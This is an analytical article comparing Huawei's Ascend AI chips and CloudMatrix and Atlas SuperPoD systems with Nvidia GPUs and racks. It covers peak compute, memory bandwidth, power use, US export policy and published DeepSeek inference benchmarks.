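# How Huawei's Ascend AI chips compare with Nvidia's GPUs

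## The chips and their specifications

Ascend is the line of AI processors that Huawei, the Chinese telecommunications and electronics company, designs for training and running large AI models. It is China's main domestic alternative to graphics processing units (GPUs) from the American company Nvidia. Some published comparisons put Huawei ahead of Nvidia, while others put it about 25 times behind. The results differ mostly because some comparisons look at single chips, others at systems that fill many racks, and others at a whole year's production.

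Huawei released the original Ascend 910 in 2019. The following year the US government barred foreign factories from making Huawei's chips, and the company redesigned the processor for domestic manufacture as the Ascend 910B, which first appeared in technical documents in October 2022. The 910C followed as Huawei's flagship of 2024. CSET, a technology-policy research centre at Georgetown University, counts the Ascend chips among China's most advanced and thinks they are probably the most widely deployed. The names are easy to confuse. Huawei also sold a first-generation model called the "910 B", with a space, and *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (Zuo, Lin and colleagues, 2025), the most detailed public account of the 910C, by Huawei's own engineers, calls the chip simply "Ascend 910".

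The Nvidia chips usually used for comparison are the A100, which was the state of the art in 2020; the H100, from the next generation, Hopper; and the B200, from the generation after that, Blackwell. The H20 is a Hopper chip that Nvidia weakened for the Chinese market because the United States has required licences since 2022 to export the most capable chips to China (ABC News, *What to know about Nvidia, its chips and US export policy*, 2026).

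### What a specification sheet lists

The main specification of an AI chip is its peak performance, the number of arithmetic operations it would complete each second if every arithmetic unit worked in every clock cycle. It is usually given in TFLOPS (trillions of operations per second) or PFLOPS (quadrillions). Real programs achieve only a share of the peak, called utilisation, because chips spend time waiting for data and for one another. Utilisation varies from chip to chip, so the 910C can have 76% of an H100's peak performance but run at about 60% of its speed. xpu.pub's *Huawei Ascend 910* repeats the 60% figure from DeepSeek reports that have since been deleted.

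A chip's peak speed depends on its precision, the number format in which it calculates. BF16 and FP16 use 16 bits per number, FP8 and INT8 use 8, and FP4 uses 4. Halving the bits usually doubles the operations per second and halves the memory a model needs, but it can reduce accuracy. Nvidia also advertises "sparse" peaks, which are twice as high because they assume that half the numbers in a matrix are zeros the chip can skip. A fair comparison uses dense peaks, which assume no skipping, at the same precision. Sixteen bits is the most convenient because every chip discussed here supports it.

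A die is one piece of silicon. A package is the finished chip, which may hold several dies and their high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory dies right beside the processor. HBM capacity limits the size of the model a chip can hold, and HBM bandwidth, measured in terabytes per second (TB/s), limits how fast the model's numbers can reach the arithmetic units.

Large models need many chips, so the links between chips also matter. A scale-up domain is a group of chips with links so fast that they can work almost as one machine. The Chinese AI company DeepSeek built clusters from Nvidia's H800, an export version of the H100. In these clusters, the eight GPUs in each server form a scale-up domain joined by fast NVLink connections, and slower InfiniBand connects the servers.

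### How Huawei's peak figures come about

Peak figures are products of a chip's design parameters. CSET worked out those of the 910B with this formula:

peak TFLOPS = 8,704 × number of cores × clock speed in GHz ÷ 1,000

A 910B's peak speed is its number of active AI cores times its clock speed times the number of 16-bit operations each core completes per cycle. The core's matrix unit, which multiplies blocks of numbers, does most of these operations, and two vector units, which handle element-by-element work, do the rest. A 910B with 24 active cores at 1.8 GHz has a peak of 376 TFLOPS. Huawei sells versions with 20 to 25 active cores and peaks of 280 to 400 TFLOPS, so a 910B can be somewhat slower than Nvidia's A100 or over a quarter faster, depending on the version.

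CSET also used the formula to identify a probable misprint in Huawei's documents, which list the 910B3's clock speed as 1.65 GHz. That would give it the same number of cores and clock speed as the 910B4, but the documents rate the 910B3 at 313 TFLOPS and the 910B4 at 280. The formula gives 313 TFLOPS for 20 cores at 1.8 GHz, which suggests that 1.8 GHz is the correct speed.

The best 910B has a stated peak of 400 TFLOPS, 80 more than the original 910. CSET attributes 40 of those 80 to a higher clock speed and 20 to the second vector unit in each core. The other 20 come from a change in how Huawei calculated the peak, which included only the matrix units for the 910 but both the matrix and vector units for the 910B. By the newer method, the 910 would have had a peak of 340 TFLOPS, which reduces the improvement from 25% to about 18%. Huawei may have had a good reason for the change, since CSET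 notes that software apparently could not use the 910's vector units for machine-learning calculations, so leaving them out would have been the honest choice at the time.

The 910B achieved this gain despite having fewer active cores than the original chip, which had 30 to 32. *Huawei's homegrown AI chip examined*, from Tom's Hardware, describes die photographs that also show the reduction. CSET suspects that the domestic factory either produced too many defective cores or had too little capacity for a larger die. Huawei compensated partly by doubling the on-chip memory and providing up to twice the HBM, both of which help a chip get closer to its peak performance in practice.

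Huawei's 910C has two compute dies in one package. Zuo and colleagues report that each die has 24 matrix cores, so at 1.8 GHz the package reaches 2 × 376 = 752 TFLOPS. Their performance figures are consistent with this. They report 6,688 tokens per second per chip and 4.45 tokens per second per TFLOPS, which implies an 8-bit peak of about 1,503 TFLOPS, almost exactly twice 752.

Two higher figures, 780 and 800 TFLOPS, also circulate. The first fits the system total in *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384*, where the semiconductor analysts at SemiAnalysis credit Huawei's 384-chip machine with 300 PFLOPS, or 781 TFLOPS per chip. That total looks rounded, since 384 chips at 752 TFLOPS would make 289 PFLOPS. The second figure is double the 400 TFLOPS of the fastest 910B, which had 25 cores. Huawei seems to have planned a chip with twice as many cores, because CSET found early documentation that gave the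 910C 50. Later versions cut the count to 24, and CSET concluded that the 910C had ended up no better than a 910B, but the chip in Huawei's data centres has 48 cores. The 752 figure has the best support, though the choice changes any comparison by only about 6%.

Memory doubled as well. The 910C has eight HBM stacks, and if each matches the 16 GB and 400 GB/s of a 910B stack, the package has 128 GB and 3.2 TB/s. The online database EvoKernel lists the same totals under *昇腾 910C*, but its entry is weak evidence because it also lists 64 cores and four stacks, which contradict Huawei's own paper.

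| Chip | 16-bit peak, dense (TFLOPS) | Memory (GB) | Bandwidth (TB/s) | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 910B, 24 cores | 376 | 64 | 1.6 | CSET |
| Ascend 910C | 752 | 128 | 3.2 | Core and stack counts from Zuo and colleagues, values per core and stack from CSET |
| Nvidia A100 | 312 | 80 | 2.0 | Peak from CSET, memory from Nvidia's specifications |
| Nvidia H100 | 989.5 | 80 | 3.35 | Peak from CSET, memory from Nvidia's specifications |
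| Nvidia H20 | 148 | 96 | 4.0 | Nvidia's specifications |
| Nvidia B200 | 2,250 | 192 | 8.0 | Nvidia's specifications |

### The 910C beside the H100 and B200

Lennart Heim, a researcher on computing power and AI policy, estimated early on that the 910C, which he treated as two 910B dies, has about 800 TFLOPS of compute and 3.2 TB/s of memory bandwidth. That would give it about 80% of an H100's compute and about a third of a B200's. At 752 TFLOPS, the shares are 76% and 33%, so his estimate was close. SemiAnalysis also estimates that one Ascend chip has a third of a Blackwell's performance.

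Heim added that Huawei needs roughly 60% more logic silicon than Nvidia to get there. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, puts each of the 910C's two dies at about 665 square millimetres, or 1,330 in total, compared with 814 for the H100's single die. The 910C therefore uses 63% more silicon, close to Heim's figure, and delivers 24% less compute, so its performance per square millimetre is less than half the H100's. This matters much more to a manufacturer with a limited supply of good silicon than to a customer who buys finished chips.

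The chips' relative speeds barely change at 8 bits, because the H100 doubles its rate in FP8 and the 910C doubles its rate in INT8. The 910C has no FP8 mode, so a model prepared for FP8 must be converted before it can run on the chip. INT8 spaces its values evenly, while FP8 packs them more densely near zero. Zuo and colleagues consider INT8 just as efficient in practice. At 4 bits the 910C falls further behind, because it lacks the B200's FP4 mode.

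### Compute, bandwidth and the H20

The H20 has about a fifth of the 910C's peak performance. But it has more memory bandwidth than either the 910C or the H100, and for some work bandwidth matters more than peak performance.

*Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China* (Becher, 2025) describes the H20 as specially designed to meet US export limits. Those limits relied on total processing performance (TPP), which is peak TFLOPS multiplied by the bit length of the number format. The H100 has a TPP of about 15,800 and the H20 about 2,400. When Nvidia designed the H20, the rules put no comparable cap on memory bandwidth, so the company could reduce the chip's computing power and keep its memory fast.

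Whether that trade hurts performance depends on how many operations a program performs for each byte it fetches from memory. Peak compute divided by memory bandwidth gives the balance point, which is about 235 operations per byte for the 910C (752 ÷ 3.2), 295 for the H100 and 37 for the H20. Memory bandwidth limits a program's speed below this point, and compute limits it above.

A language model answers a prompt in two stages. In prefill, it processes all the prompt's tokens (words or pieces of words) together, so each weight the chip fetches is used for thousands of tokens, and speed is usually limited by compute. In decode, it generates the answer one token at a time and has to go through its weights again for every token, so speed is usually limited by memory bandwidth.

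A model with 30 billion parameters at 16 bits occupies 60 GB. Each token requires about two operations per parameter, so processing a 4,000-token prompt (prefill) requires about 240 trillion operations. At theoretical peak, that takes 0.24 seconds on an H100, 0.32 on a 910C and 1.6 on an H20. To generate a single token for a single user, the chip has to read the full 60 GB once. The H20 is the fastest at this, taking 15 milliseconds against 18 for the H100 and 19 for the 910C. Training, like prefill, runs many tokens through the model at once, so the H20 is a poor choice for it.

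Operators ease the memory bottleneck in decode by serving many users in one batch, so that each weight fetched is used for all of them. A 16-bit weight takes up two bytes and needs two operations per user, or one operation per byte for each user in the batch. The H20 therefore reaches its arithmetic limit at around 37 simultaneous users and the 910C at about 235, ignoring the memory traffic for each user's own conversation. The threshold is higher for mixture-of-experts models, in which each token passes through only a few of many sub-networks. DeepSeek-R1 sends each token to 8 of 256 experts, so an average expert receives one token in 32, and an H20 would need to process nearly 1,200 tokens at once before arithmetic became the bottleneck in those layers.

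Huawei claims in a press release, AAP's *Huawei Cloud*, that its 384-chip system averages 3 to 4 times the H20's inference performance per card. Each 910C in the system has 5.1 times the H20's compute but 0.8 times its memory bandwidth. The claim is therefore plausible for a mix of work with plenty of prefill or large decode batches. For small batches, where memory bandwidth limits speed, the specifications favour the H20.

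### The claim of 2.87 times the H20

Huawei made a bolder comparison in March 2026, when it launched the Atlas 350, an accelerator card with its newer Ascend 950PR chip. According to TrendForce's *Huawei Debuts Atlas 350 on Ascend 950PR with In-house HBM* (2026), Zhang Dixuan, head of Huawei's Ascend business, said the card delivers 1.56 PFLOPS in FP4, roughly 2.8 times the performance of the H20. Tom's Hardware gives the ratio as 2.87 in *Huawei unveils new Atlas 350 AI accelerator* (2026), but considers it impossible to verify because Hopper chips such as the H20 have no native FP4 mode.

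The 2.87 multiple appears to come from the Atlas 350's 16-bit peak rather than its FP4 peak of 1,560 TFLOPS. Huawei lists a server with eight Ascend 950DT chips, which share their compute die with the 950PR, at 12.48 PFLOPS in FP4 and 3.40 PFLOPS at 16 bits, or 1,560 and 425 TFLOPS per chip. The FP4 figure equals the Atlas 350's, so the 16-bit figure should hold for the card as well, and 425 is 2.87 times the H20's 16-bit peak of 148. For 1,560 TFLOPS to be 2.87 times the H20's figure, the H20 would have to reach 544, which matches neither its 16-bit peak nor its 8-bit peak of 296.

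So the claim almost certainly compares the two products at 16 bits, and press reports attached it to the FP4 number. It is correct for theoretical 16-bit compute, but it leaves out memory. The Atlas 350 has 112 GB, slightly more than the H20, but its bandwidth is only 1.4 TB/s. The H20's bandwidth is 4.0 TB/s, or 2.86 times as much, which almost exactly matches the Atlas 350's advantage in compute. That trade-off suits a product that Huawei markets for prefill. The Atlas 350 also draws 600 watts, 200 more than the H20. FP4 can reduce the amount of data the card has to read, but the H20 can get part of that benefit too, because software can store weights in 4 bits and expand them before the calculation.

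### Whether China can still buy the Nvidia chips

The H20 is a natural reference point for Huawei only while Chinese customers can buy it, and that has changed repeatedly. The US government halted H20 exports in April 2025 and, according to Becher, cleared them again three months later. In December 2025 President Trump said that Nvidia could also sell approved Chinese customers the H200, a version of the H100 with more and faster memory. The Commerce Department began reviewing H200 licence applications case by case in January 2026.

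China then restricted H200 imports to reduce its dependence on American technology, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026), a Reuters report. Several large internet companies obtained about 10,000 H200s each, while some 600,000 remained in Hong Kong awaiting permission to enter the mainland. Nvidia still sold $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper products to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October 2026. On 17 November its interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said without giving a reason that the company was no longer shipping them and had no current plans to resume. Her statement appears to cover the H20 as well as the H200, since both are Hopper chips, though she did not name the H20.

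The announcement came during the 11 days between the resignation of Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and his reinstatement. ABC News' *Jensen Huang has argued chip sales to China will help the US* (2026) reported on 1 December that Huang has since defended sales to China before Congress, arguing that a ban would push China to build up its own chip industry.

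## System estimates: CloudMatrix 384 against GB200 NVL72

Huawei makes up for the 910C's lower performance by connecting more chips. Its CloudMatrix 384 joins 384 910Cs in one scale-up domain, while Nvidia's GB200 NVL72 joins 72 Blackwell GPUs. In April 2025, SemiAnalysis estimated that Huawei's system has almost 1.7 times the compute of Nvidia's but draws about four times the power. Which system suits a customer better depends on whether compute or electricity is harder for them to get.

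### The two machines

CloudMatrix 384 fills 16 racks. Twelve hold 32 Ascend chips each, and the other four hold only network switches. According to Zuo and colleagues, the compute racks contain 48 servers, each with eight 910Cs, four of Huawei's Kunpeng CPUs and seven switch chips. Each switch chip has 16 links to the switch racks, for a total of 48 × 7 × 16 = 5,376 links, which is also the number of ports in the switch racks. The links out of a server can carry as much traffic as the chips inside it can send, so the network is non-blocking: all the chips can communicate at full speed at once. Zuo and colleagues report that bandwidth is less than 3% lower between servers than within one.

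Copper cables can carry such fast signals only a short distance, so Huawei uses 6,912 optical transceivers, which convert electrical signals to light and back. SemiAnalysis rates each one at 400 gigabits per second, but Tom's Hardware's *Huawei's new AI CloudMatrix cluster beats Nvidia's GB200 by brute force* gives 800. The lower figure fits better with the 910C's scale-up bandwidth, which Tom's Hardware lists as 2,800 gigabits per second. SemiAnalysis counts 14 transceivers per chip, apparently seven at each end of the scale-up links, and 7 × 400 = 2,800.

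The GB200 NVL72 has 72 GPUs and 36 CPUs in one rack, close enough together to connect with copper cables. Each GPU can send 900 GB/s to the rest of the rack, over twice the 910C's rate of roughly 400 GB/s. Traffic that leaves the rack slows to 50 GB/s per GPU. Nvidia announced a system that linked 256 H100s optically in 2022, but SemiAnalysis notes that the company never put it into production because the transceivers made it too expensive, power-hungry and unreliable.

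### Where the efficiency figures come from

SemiAnalysis puts CloudMatrix 384 at 300 PFLOPS at BF16 and the GB200 NVL72 at 180. Huawei's Eric Xu (2025), in *Groundbreaking SuperPoD Interconnect*, also gives 300 for the Atlas 900 A3 SuperPoD, the hardware on which Huawei runs CloudMatrix. At 752 TFLOPS per chip, CloudMatrix would have 1.60 times the NVL72's compute instead of 1.67 times. CloudMatrix also has 3.6 times as much HBM (49.2 TB against 13.8 TB) and 2.1 times as much memory bandwidth (1,229 TB/s against 576 TB/s).

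The current version of SemiAnalysis's article puts Huawei's power draw at 4.1 times Nvidia's. Dividing that by each of Huawei's advantages gives the extra power it needs for the same amount of each resource:

- **Compute:** 4.1 ÷ 1.67 = about 2.5 times the power per operation.
- **Memory bandwidth:** 4.1 ÷ 2.13 = about 1.9 times the power per TB/s.
- **Memory capacity:** 4.1 ÷ 3.57 = about 1.15 times the power per terabyte, which SemiAnalysis gives as 1.2.

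Tom's Hardware instead reports 2.3 times the power per operation because it used an earlier version of the estimate. That version listed CloudMatrix at 559 kilowatts (kW) and the GB200 NVL72 at 145 kW, a ratio of 3.9. ChinaTalk's *How Much AI Does $1 Get You in China vs America?* uses 599.8 kW for CloudMatrix, which matches the newer ratio of 4.1. The performance estimates are the same in both versions, so the difference in power per operation comes entirely from the increase of about 40 kW in CloudMatrix's estimated power.

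A third figure, 2.6, appears in the subtitle of SemiAnalysis's article, although the text has 2.5. Using 752 TFLOPS per chip gives 2.6, but SemiAnalysis may have calculated it differently. All three figures compare theoretical peak performance with estimated power for the whole system, including its network.

### Per chip, per rack and per watt

Which system leads depends on the unit of comparison and the precision. Both systems double their 16-bit speed at 8 bits, but only Nvidia's doubles again at 4 bits, because the 910C has no FP4 mode and stays at its 8-bit rate. Nvidia lists the GB200 NVL72 at 720 PFLOPS for both FP8 and FP4, but only the FP8 figure assumes sparsity, so the dense FP8 peak is 360 PFLOPS. The table gives dense peaks in PFLOPS, with Huawei's figure first, and uses 600 kW for CloudMatrix's power.

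| Basis | 16-bit | 8-bit | 4-bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole system | 300 vs 180 (Huawei leads 1.7×) | 600 vs 360 (Huawei leads 1.7×) | 600 vs 720 (Nvidia leads 1.2×) |
| Per chip | 0.78 vs 2.5 (Nvidia leads 3.2×) | 1.6 vs 5 (Nvidia leads 3.2×) | 1.6 vs 10 (Nvidia leads 6.4×) |
| Per rack | 19 vs 180 (Nvidia leads 9.6×) | 38 vs 360 (Nvidia leads 9.6×) | 38 vs 720 (Nvidia leads 19×) |
| Per kilowatt | 0.50 vs 1.24 (Nvidia leads 2.5×) | 1.0 vs 2.5 (Nvidia leads 2.5×) | 1.0 vs 5.0 (Nvidia leads 5×) |

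Huawei leads only when its 16-rack system is compared with Nvidia's single rack, and then only at 8 bits or more. Nvidia has since widened its advantage at 4 bits with the GB300 NVL72, which delivers 1,080 PFLOPS of dense FP4, or 1.8 times CloudMatrix. The per-rack row overstates Huawei's difficulty in one respect, because CloudMatrix takes up more floor space but its racks are easier to power and cool, averaging about 37 kW each, a quarter of the power of Nvidia's.

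The energy needed to generate an answer depends on utilisation as well as peak operations per watt. Nobody appears to have published measured energy per token for CloudMatrix 384. *Characterization of Request and Token Energy Costs for LLM Inference Workloads* (2026) used the energy counters in Nvidia's H100 and H200 GPUs and found that larger batches and longer answers can reduce energy per token by spreading fixed energy use over more tokens. A fair test of Huawei's system against Nvidia's would therefore need the same model, batch size and answer length on both.

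Software also affects energy per token. Shan, Quilici and Chen (2026), in *DeepSeekV4 1.6T Day 0 to Day 43 Performance Over Time*, tracked Nvidia's B200 as engineers tuned it for a new DeepSeek model. In about six weeks, its output rose from 300,000 to nearly 500,000 tokens per second per megawatt, so the energy per token fell from about 3.3 joules to 2. These figures are based on throughput and the power allotted to each GPU rather than measured power. Even so, a gain of almost 1.7 times from software alone is large compared with a hardware gap of 2.5 times.

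### Does power matter in China?

SemiAnalysis argues that CloudMatrix's inefficiency is not a major handicap in China, which has added as much generating capacity since 2011 as the entire US grid has. Electricity prices support this argument. Tom's Hardware reports that they were as low as $56 per megawatt-hour in some Chinese regions in 2025. At that price, running a CloudMatrix at full power for a year costs about $295,000, less than 4% of its purchase price, which ChinaTalk puts at roughly $8 million. Nvidia racks with the same peak compute would use about $119,000 worth of electricity, so the inefficiency costs around $176,000 a year, excluding cooling.

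Several Chinese technology companies have nevertheless complained to regulators about the cost of using less efficient domestic chips, Il Sole 24 Ore reports. Provinces such as Gansu, Guizhou and Inner Mongolia responded with subsidies that cut electricity bills by up to half for large data centres running on Chinese chips. Trivium China's *China subsidizes power for AI data centers* (2025) links the policy directly to CloudMatrix, since a larger system that uses more power is easier to accept when local governments cover part of the electricity bill.

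Cheap power does not increase the supply of chips, though, and CloudMatrix uses over five times as many as the GB200 NVL72. ChinaTalk calculates that a 400-megawatt data centre could power 2,154 of Nvidia's racks or 520 CloudMatrix systems. At theoretical peak, the Nvidia site would have about 388,000 PFLOPS and the Huawei site 156,000. For training, ChinaTalk estimates a smaller gap, about 248,000 PFLOPS against 128,000, because it assumes that memory bandwidth limits both systems.

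A Chinese operator would need about 1,290 CloudMatrix systems to match the Nvidia site's peak performance. They would draw about 775 megawatts, against 312 for the Nvidia racks, and China could probably supply the extra power. Chips would still be in short supply, because the systems would contain nearly 500,000 910Cs, against 155,000 Blackwell GPUs. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei produced 800,000 Ascend chips of all kinds in 2025, so this one site would take over 60% of a year's output.

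### How far weaker chips can be combined

Peak performance grows in proportion to the number of chips, but real performance may grow more slowly because the chips spend more time exchanging data. Chris McGuire, who worked on technology policy at the US National Security Council and the State Department, says in ChinaTalk's *AI Hardware Net Assessment* that weaker chips can be combined "to a point", and that how far is "a big question". His analyses in government assumed no loss of performance from combining chips, partly because the loss was hard to model and partly because he thought China could overcome it. He is more doubtful about how many systems Huawei can build than about this loss, since even an excellent design gives China little if only a few exist.

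A large domain helps most when serving mixture-of-experts models. In each expert layer, the system sends every token's data to the chips that hold its chosen experts (dispatch) and then gathers the results (combine). A larger domain keeps this traffic on the fast network, while experts in separate eight-GPU servers have to exchange it over slow links. Spreading the experts over more chips also means that each chip reads fewer weights and uses each one for more tokens.

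Shan and colleagues got up to five times the B200's throughput from a GB200 NVL72 at some settings, although the two use nearly the same GPU. Part of that gain came from running prefill and decode on separate GPUs, but they attribute the rack's advantage mainly to its 72-GPU domain.

CloudMatrix can spread a model across even more chips. Zuo and colleagues ran DeepSeek-R1 with one expert on each of 320 dies, or 160 chips, more than twice the number in an NVL72. They also timed the communication steps across 256 dies and compared the results with those for an H800 cluster using 256 GPUs. Dispatch took 152 microseconds on CloudMatrix and 194 on the H800s, and combine took 149 on CloudMatrix and 360 on the H800s.

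Dispatch bandwidth per die, however, fell from 71 GB/s with 8 dies to 54 GB/s with 256, and Zuo and colleagues acknowledge a scaling bottleneck in their software. The H800 cluster is also a weak baseline because its fast links connect only eight GPUs. The tests suggest that CloudMatrix's network is better than those of older Nvidia clusters, but they did not include an NVL72.

### The Atlas 950 SuperPoD

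Huawei's next system, the Atlas 950 SuperPoD, takes the same approach much further. It connects up to 8,192 Ascend 950DT chips in 160 cabinets, 32 of which hold only network equipment, and covers 1,000 square metres. Xu announced it in September 2025 for release in the fourth quarter of 2026, and said it would have 6.7 times the computing power of Nvidia's planned NVL144. Huawei first exhibited a full system in July 2026. Sing Tao Daily's *昇騰950算力是英偉達同級別6.7倍* (2026) repeats the 6.7 figure from a brokerage report, but it is the same figure Xu gave ten months earlier, before anyone outside Huawei could have tested the system.

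The arithmetic is correct at FP8. Xu gives the SuperPoD 8 EFLOPS (8,000 PFLOPS), and Tom's Hardware's *Huawei unveils Atlas 950 SuperCluster* gives the NVL144 1.2 EFLOPS, a ratio of 6.7. At FP4 the figures are 16 and 3.6 EFLOPS, so the ratio drops to 4.4. It may be lower still, because Huawei has since listed servers whose 950DTs each reach 1.56 PFLOPS at FP4 instead of 2. With those chips, the SuperPoD would have 12.8 EFLOPS, or 3.5 times the NVL144.

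The SuperPoD has more total compute than Nvidia's NVL144 but much less per chip. Xu says it has 56.8 times as many processors, but that figure uses the 144 in "NVL144", which counts dies. Each Rubin GPU, the successor to Blackwell, has two dies, so the rack holds 72 packages, and Epoch AI notes that Nvidia renamed it NVL72 in 2026. Huawei counts the 950DT as one chip, though it also has two compute dies. Counting packages for both systems, the SuperPoD has 114 times as many chips and 6.7 times the FP8 compute. Each Rubin GPU therefore has about 17 times the FP8 peak of a 950DT and, using Xu's figures, about 26 times its FP4 peak.

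In Nvidia's rack, all the GPUs can send data to one another at full bandwidth at the same time. Huawei achieved this with 384 chips, but Epoch AI says it cannot do so with 8,192 and has to build the network in layers. Huawei connects 64 chips in a rack, 16 racks in a group of 1,024 chips, and eight groups in the full system. Data for a distant chip passes through several shared links, any of which may be congested.

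Huawei advertises 2 TB/s of interconnect bandwidth per chip, which Epoch AI takes to mean 1 TB/s in each direction. A chip can send data into the network at that rate, but the data may not reach a chip at the other end of the SuperPoD at the same rate. Huawei has not published the bandwidth between distant pairs of chips or the bisection bandwidth, the rate at which one half of the system can send data to the other. Without these figures, outsiders cannot tell how much of the 8 EFLOPS a single job could use if its chips had to communicate across the whole system.

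Nvidia would face a similar problem at that scale. Matching the SuperPoD's FP8 peak would take about seven Rubin racks, and data would move between racks over a much slower network than the one inside them. A large job could therefore use either about 500 fast chips in seven tightly connected groups or 8,192 slower chips in a layered network. Which system is better depends on how much communication the software can keep local.

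## Measured performance in inference and training

Published measurements of Ascend chips are scarce, and hardly any compare them with Nvidia's on the same model under the same conditions. No published test supports the most quoted figure, that a 910C reaches 60% of an H100's inference performance.

### The claim of 60% of an H100

The 60 percent figure spread in February 2025 from an article by AGIHunt, an account on the Chinese messaging service WeChat, which attributed it to DeepSeek's researchers. Qi, a reporter at The Standard in Hong Kong, reported it as "up to 60 percent" of the H100's performance in "reasoning tasks". Chinese uses the same word for reasoning and inference, so AGIHunt's article probably meant inference. Tom's Hardware's *DeepSeek research suggests Huawei's Ascend 910C delivers 60% of Nvidia H100 inference* left out "up to", presenting a maximum as a typical value.

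DeepSeek never published the model, precision, batch size or latency of its test, which can greatly affect the results. When Zuo and colleagues later ran a single model on the 910C, each chip generated between 538 and 2,733 tokens per second, depending on how quickly each user had to receive tokens and how long the prompts and answers were.

On paper, the 910C has 76 to 81% of the H100's compute, depending on which peak figure is used, and about 96% of its memory bandwidth. A result of 60% therefore implies lower utilisation. The 910C achieved 74 to 79% of the H100's utilisation if compute limited the test, or 63% if memory bandwidth did. Immature software could explain much of the shortfall, and Tom's Hardware says that hand-tuning the chip's code could raise its efficiency.

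The claim also changed as others repeated it. McGuire's *China's AI Chip Deficit*, published by the Council on Foreign Relations, uses the 60% figure to support a statement about training, although the figure came from inference. McGuire later writes that the H100 is "60 percent better" than the 910C, but if the 910C has 60% of the H100's performance, the H100 is 67% better (1 ÷ 0.6 = 1.67). This is a small error compared with applying an inference result to training. McGuire may well be right that Nvidia's chips are far better for training, but he cannot show it with this figure.

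### DeepSeek-R1 on CloudMatrix 384

The most detailed measurements of the 910C come from a June 2025 paper by Zuo and colleagues, engineers at Huawei and the Chinese AI infrastructure company SiliconFlow. They ran DeepSeek-R1, a model with 671 billion parameters, on 256 of the 384 chips in a CloudMatrix. Six groups of 16 chips handled prefill, and the other 160 chips worked together on decode.

In the paper's main results, the 910C processed 6,688 tokens per second per chip in prefill and generated 1,943 in decode, with each user receiving a new token in under 50 milliseconds. Dividing by the chip's INT8 peak of about 1,504 TFLOPS gives 4.45 and 1.29 tokens per second per TFLOPS. The paper's Nvidia figures use FP8 and a peak of about 1,979 TFLOPS. Huawei and SiliconFlow took the H800 results from DeepSeek and the H100 results from the developers of SGLang, an open-source program for serving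 language models, rather than running the Nvidia tests themselves.

| Stage and source of the result | Chip | Tokens/s per chip | Tokens/s per TFLOPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prefill, default run | Ascend 910C | 5,655 | 3.76 |
| Prefill, SGLang default run | H100 | 6,288 | 3.18 |
| Prefill, DeepSeek blog | H800 | 4,026 | 2.03 |
| Prefill, perfect balancing assumed | Ascend 910C | 6,688 | 4.45 |
| Prefill, SGLang with perfect balancing assumed | H100 | 7,417 | 3.75 |
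| Prefill, DeepSeek performance profile | H800 | 7,839 | 3.96 |
| Decode | Ascend 910C | 1,943 | 1.29 |
| Decode, SGLang | H100 | 2,172 | 1.10 |
| Decode, DeepSeek blog | H800 | 1,850 | 0.93 |
| Decode, DeepSeek performance profile | H800 | 2,325 | 1.17 |

The 910C's figure of 6,688 tokens per second is a projection that assumes every expert in the mixture-of-experts model receives an equal share of tokens. In practice, some experts receive more than others, and the chips that hold the less-used ones have to wait. In the default run, the 910C processed 5,655 tokens per second, 15% less than the projection. The H100's figure of 7,417 rests on the same assumption, and Zuo and colleagues suspect that DeepSeek's H800 profile also reflects nearly perfect balancing.

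Nvidia's GPUs have higher absolute throughput in most of the comparisons. The H100 is 11% faster than the 910C in the default prefill runs and 12% faster in decode. The H800 profile shows throughput 17% higher than the 910C's idealised prefill result and 20% higher in decode. The 910C beats only the figures from DeepSeek's blog, for which the paper gives no batch size.

Per unit of peak compute, Huawei leads every like-for-like comparison, by 17 to 19% over the H100 and 10 to 12% over the H800 profile. DeepSeek-R1 uses about 37 billion parameters per token, so each token needs about 74 billion operations, ignoring attention, the step that relates each token to earlier ones. By this rough estimate, the 910C used about 28% of its peak compute in the default prefill run, and the H100 about 23%.

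Normalising this way reflects the software and the balance of the system more than the speed of the chip. It also suits prefill better than decode, which is often limited by memory bandwidth. Per TB/s of bandwidth, the 910C generated about 607 tokens per second in decode and the H100 about 648, a 7% lead for Nvidia.

The decode tests did not use identical settings either. The 910C served 96 requests at a time per chip and took 49.4 milliseconds per token, while the H100 served 128 and took about 55.6. Both results also rely on multi-token prediction, in which the model predicts an extra token at each step and keeps it if it is correct. They are based on an assumed success rate of 70%, which yields 1.7 tokens per step. At a success rate of 50%, the 910C's throughput would fall from 1,943 to about 1,714 tokens per second. According to Shan and colleagues, Huawei has since switched to publishing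 the time per decode step and leaves users to multiply by the number of tokens their own work yields.

Throughput drops sharply when users need faster answers. Zuo and colleagues had to cut the batch from 96 requests to 8 to deliver a token to each user every 15 milliseconds, and each chip's output fell to 538 tokens per second. Each user then received about 67 tokens per second instead of 20, but an operator would need 3.6 times as many chips for the same total output.

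CloudMatrix's fast network probably helps explain why the 910C reached about 90% of an H100's performance in this test, well above the earlier 60%. Zuo and colleagues split each batch in two so that the chips could calculate on one half while exchanging data for the other. This raised decode throughput by 6 to 9% on CloudMatrix, while SGLang's developers reported a 35% gain on H100s. Zuo's team attributes the smaller gain to CloudMatrix's faster communication, which leaves less waiting time for the method to remove. A 910C in an ordinary eight-chip server would not have this network.

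The model lost little accuracy when converted from FP8 to INT8. On 16 benchmarks, the converted model's scores were close to those of DeepSeek's own service. It scored 90.8% against 91.1% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, and 79.0% against 78.1% on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition.

### The Ascend 950 in 2026

In *The Huawei-DeepSeek Symbiosis*, Shan and Patel (2026) of SemiAnalysis tested an Ascend 950PR with 28 matrix cores and 128 GiB of memory. They timed chains of small reads in which each read had to finish before the next could start. The delay stayed near 134 nanoseconds with up to 18 blocks of work running at once and rose to 182 nanoseconds with 56. It jumped to 391 nanoseconds with 64 blocks, because the chip has 56 vector cores and the remaining eight blocks had to wait for a second round. They also compared delays from core to core to identify which of the chip's two dies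 each core was on.

Such tests help programmers decide where to place data, but they do not measure how fast the chip runs a language model. Huawei also sorts its chips by the quality of their cores and memory and sells them in many combinations, so a 950PR in a customer's server may perform differently from the one SemiAnalysis tested.

DeepSeek's V4 model, released in April 2026, offered a more practical test. Shan and colleagues found that only Nvidia's and Huawei's software worked well with it on the first day, and DeepSeek served part of its official traffic on Huawei chips from the start. Only Nvidia's software had been ready when DeepSeek released V3 and R1. AMD's MI355X ran V4 on the first day, but it gave each user only one or two tokens per second.

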